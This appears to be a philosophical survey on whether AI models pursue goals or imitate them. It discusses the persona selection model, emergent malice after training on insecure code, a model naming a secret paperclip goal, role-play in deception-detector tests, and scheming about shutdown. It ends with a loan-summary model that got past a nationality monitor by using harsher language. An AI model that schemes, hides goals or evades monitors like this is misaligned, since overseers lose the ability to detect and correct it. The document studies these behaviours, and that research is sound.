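New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. According to a standard theory, giving someone a new name requires intending to refer to them.

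The intention might come from a human instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find problems with each:

- **The people who rate answers during training.** Models that haven't had this training also seem to write meaningful text.
- **The model's makers.** *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind, based on what a model's designers intend. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
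- **The user.** A randomly generated prompt could happen to ask for a new name, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, readers could learn from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

One can also deny that the text means anything, as Mallory (2023) does in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a narrower version, on which only the new names lack meaning. They conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give these words.

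This is weak evidence about goals. Hospital software that replaces patients' names with invented ones also produces new names for real people, and we can explain this without supposing that the software wants anything. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the hospital's staff supply the intention, but their argument would then depend on whether their objection to appealing to the makers' intentions succeeds. Intending to use a name for the length of one answer is also very different from pursuing an aim despite obstacles.

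In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman consider what an interpretationist should say about a chatbot's desires. They judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out. "It wants to predict the next word" does badly on these criteria. It may be accurate, but to use it we would already have to know which words are likely. "It wants to give the user a correct answer" lets us immediately predict the reply when somebody asks for the capital of Peru. But it loses that advantage if we have to keep replacing it with another goal whenever the prompt changes.

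### Characters that developers train

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published an account of where an assistant's apparent goals come from. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan's group, among others.

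In one of their examples, researchers trained models to put security flaws into programs. The models also began to express a wish to harm people, although the training examples had nothing to do with that. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for flawed programs. The account explains both results by the sort of person who would write each answer. Somebody who secretly adds flaws is probably malicious, while somebody who adds them on request is only doing as asked.

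A model's stated goal can be weak evidence of what it pursues, as another example shows. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a few words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by naming that goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world, and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged such a goal. The model more likely filled in the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have.

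They describe several views of where the goals might lie, without claiming that the Assistant character explains everything. Each view suggests something an investigator could look for.

| View | Where the goals are | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating system** | Only in the characters. The model just runs them | Aims change completely when the character changes |
| **Router** | Partly in how the model chooses a character | Each reply fits some character, but the switches all lead to one result, such as longer conversations |
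| **Actor** | In a second humanlike character that plays the Assistant | The same human motive appears behind different roles |
| **Shoggoth** (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, here wearing a mask) | In the model itself, and possibly unlike any human goal | The same outcome recurs under every character, including those with no reason to want it |

Training by reward could move a model down this table. A model learning to predict text does well by matching what somebody wrote, but under reward training it does well by getting results, such as a program that passes its checks, even if no person would have worked that way. Marks and colleagues note that networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, so reward can produce goal-seeking behaviour with nobody to imitate.

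They give two reasons why chatbots may still depend on characters. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had, and adapting a ready-made character is an easy way to learn to behave like a helpful person. They expect the first reason to weaken as companies use more reward training. They had the impression, not based on measurement, that the character didn't become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025.

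In one experiment, they looked for preferences outside the Assistant's own words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue in the *user's* voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The effect persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each. Before its later training, the same model gave each side about 50 per cent.

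The later training therefore affects more than the Assistant's lines, which counts against the strictest form of the operating-system view. But the example pairs a harmless task with a harmful one, and a general tendency to steer away from harmful text would produce the same result. Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a numbered recipe for anthrax. A better test would pair two harmless tasks, one the model usually chooses and one it usually avoids.

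Other text outside conversations also counts against the shoggoth view. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with code, as though the request were a line in a file. Marks and colleagues see no more sign of steady goals in such text than in text from models without the later training.

### Does imitation exclude goals?

A program that imitates a chess champion only by replaying recorded games, like Block's table of stored answers, has no move to play in a position that isn't in the records. A perfect imitator would find the champion's move even there, with nothing to copy, so something in it must connect possible moves with winning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that we can learn little about how a model predicts the next word from knowing that it was trained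 to do so. The fact that a model only predicts text is therefore not a reason to deny that it has goals.

This argument works best under the predictive standard and in situations unlike those in training. It is weaker for real models, which imitate imperfectly and may rely on shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar positions. It also leaves open whose goal winning is. The same program could imitate a beginner and lose, so winning is the program's goal only when it imitates a champion.

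An actor playing a thief imitates the goal of stealing a wallet. That goal predicts what he does on stage, but not that he gives the wallet back after the performance. The goal of performing well predicts both the theft and the return. To apply this test to an AI model, an investigator has to find a similar point, where the model stops the behaviour because its role has ended.

The argument fails if the wallet is real and the actor keeps it. A model that plays a thief while it has access to a bank account may be in the same position. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds similarly argued that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do as much harm as a person under real threat. While the model stays in character, the character's goal is the one that matters for predicting what the whole system will do with the account.

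A pursued goal can begin as imitation. A child who copies an older sister's piano practice may end up wanting to play well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a "supplemented" form of interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it only if certain background conditions hold. Adding a condition that the behaviour wasn't learned by copying would rule out many human goals as well. Whether a goal is pursued or imitated depends on what keeps the behaviour going now, which may differ from what started it. For example, a rat that first pressed a lever to get food may later press it from habit.

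### Tests that separate imitation from pursuit

One test is whether the system finds new means where no example exists. The investigator could invent a programming language after the model's training has ended, describe its rules and include a fault that the usual repairs make worse. A model that copies the usual sequence of repairs should fail. Success shows that the system can adapt its means to the goal, but a good imitator of programmers would pass too. It is also hard to be sure the means are new to a model that has read so much text. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much later training can add to a model's abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their earlier training text. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

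The investigator can also change the wording, the language or the character and check whether the aim stays the same. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report two cases with different results. In one, test prompts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro fictional roles, such as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and gaze as a novelist would. When the researchers told models in these roles to stop role-playing and describe themselves, they nearly always stopped playing the part.

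In the second case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that this prompt changed what the model "believed" about itself instead of giving it a part to play. An investigator who changes the character a system plays may therefore also change its beliefs, and a change in beliefs alone can change how the system pursues the same goal.

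If an aim disappears when someone says "stop role-playing", it was probably part of the role. An aim that survives translation into French doesn't depend on particular English phrases, but it may still belong to the Assistant character, which the model plays in French too. To attribute the aim to the model, an investigator would have to find it in characters that have no reason to share it, using prompts with no common instruction that would explain the result.

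The remaining test is whether a system does what achieves the goal or copies what people usually do. Suppose a model runs a simulated shop, and its sales records show that customers there buy less when prices end in 99. A model that pursues profit should drop such prices, while one that copies shopkeepers will probably keep them.

### Human bias against the information given

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran a questionnaire version of this test on two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth exactly the same but that people preferred one of them and would, for example, rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. Each model took part in 200 separate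 sessions.

Mimicry was less common when it lowered the expected pay-off, but it did not disappear. When the sure amount was 10, copying people's preference did not reduce the expected value, and 37.5 per cent of sessions did so. When the sure amount was 5, copying halved the expected value, and the share fell to 17 per cent.

In the second study, the reported choices gave no evidence of which currency people preferred. The models were told, for instance, that people would rather have 12 Tenits than 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but the models were also told that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently", and a human reader might well take the examples to illustrate a preference. Without a human comparison group, we can't tell whether the models reasoned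 worse than people would.

The other two studies concerned *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models could accept or reject coin tosses in which they would win $6 or lose an amount that started at $2. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, its loss aversion is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. A value of 1 means losses and gains count equally. Before choosing, the models read either a made-up experiment or the abstract of a real review of research.

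| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people avoided losses | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people took risks | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people took risks | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| A review that found strong loss aversion (1.96) | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| A review that found almost none (1.07) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The models' choices followed the reported behaviour, and it made almost no difference whether the report covered 43 people or more than 10,000. The made-up experiments are better evidence of mimicry than the reviews, because only the prompt for the reviews told the models to answer using *only* the information provided. A model that adopted the review's figure may just have been following that instruction.

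Yechiam and Tarabeih also asked GPT-4o about all the coin tosses at once. The report of human behaviour then affected its choices only when the possible loss equalled the gain, so that accepting and rejecting had the same expected value. In the other tosses, it chose according to the pay-offs. How much a model copies people can therefore depend on how the questions are arranged, so testing it in a single format isn't enough to show that it's a mimic. As with other questionnaires, the answers don't show what the models would work for.

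### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. The best-known case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who seemed to combine signs into sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of him, he found that many of the signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

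A prompt can cue a model much as Nim's teachers cued him. If it tells the model to reach its goal at all costs and then mentions that somebody plans to switch the model off, a reply about avoiding shutdown may only complete the story in the prompt. Researchers can test for this in a way nobody could with Nim, by running the same scene thousands of times with one hint removed each time. The possibility of imitation mainly weakens claims about what the model wants. Even an imitated scheme can cause damage if the model has real tools, so a developer has reason to act on it before anyone knows whether the model was pursuing a goal or imitating one.

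Smith and colleagues explain why such claims are harder to test for models than for animals. We can often infer an animal's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. A hungry dog that ignores a bowl of food probably doesn't know the food is there. We are unsure what a model wants, if anything, and its apparent beliefs can change with the prompt. In conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so we can't catch it saying one thing and doing another. Giving the model tools helps with this, but Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations.

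They give the example of a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model might have been planning to avoid the penalty, or it might just have picked up a habit of describing some applicants harshly. To find out, an investigator could tell it that the monitor now penalises harsh language and allows mentions of nationality. A model that was planning should then start mentioning nationality, while one acting from habit would keep writing equally harsh summaries.
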